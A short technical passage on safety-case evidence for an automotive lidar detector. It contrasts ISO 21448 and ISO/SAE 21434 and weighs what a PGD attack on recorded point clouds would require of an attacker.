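Evidence for one standard rarely satisfies another. A low failure rate in random noise supports a case under ISO 21448 but is almost no evidence of how the system would withstand an attacker. Under ISO/SAE 21434, assessors consider what the attacker needs, such as expertise, equipment, knowledge of the system and time. A PGD attack on a recorded scan needs the network's weights and the ability to rewrite the point cloud inside the vehicle. Somebody with that much access could delete the car's points, so protecting the data connection should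 come before making the detector resist 2 cm shifts. None of the three standards sets a limit in centimetres, so the manufacturer has to derive one from the driving task and justify it.
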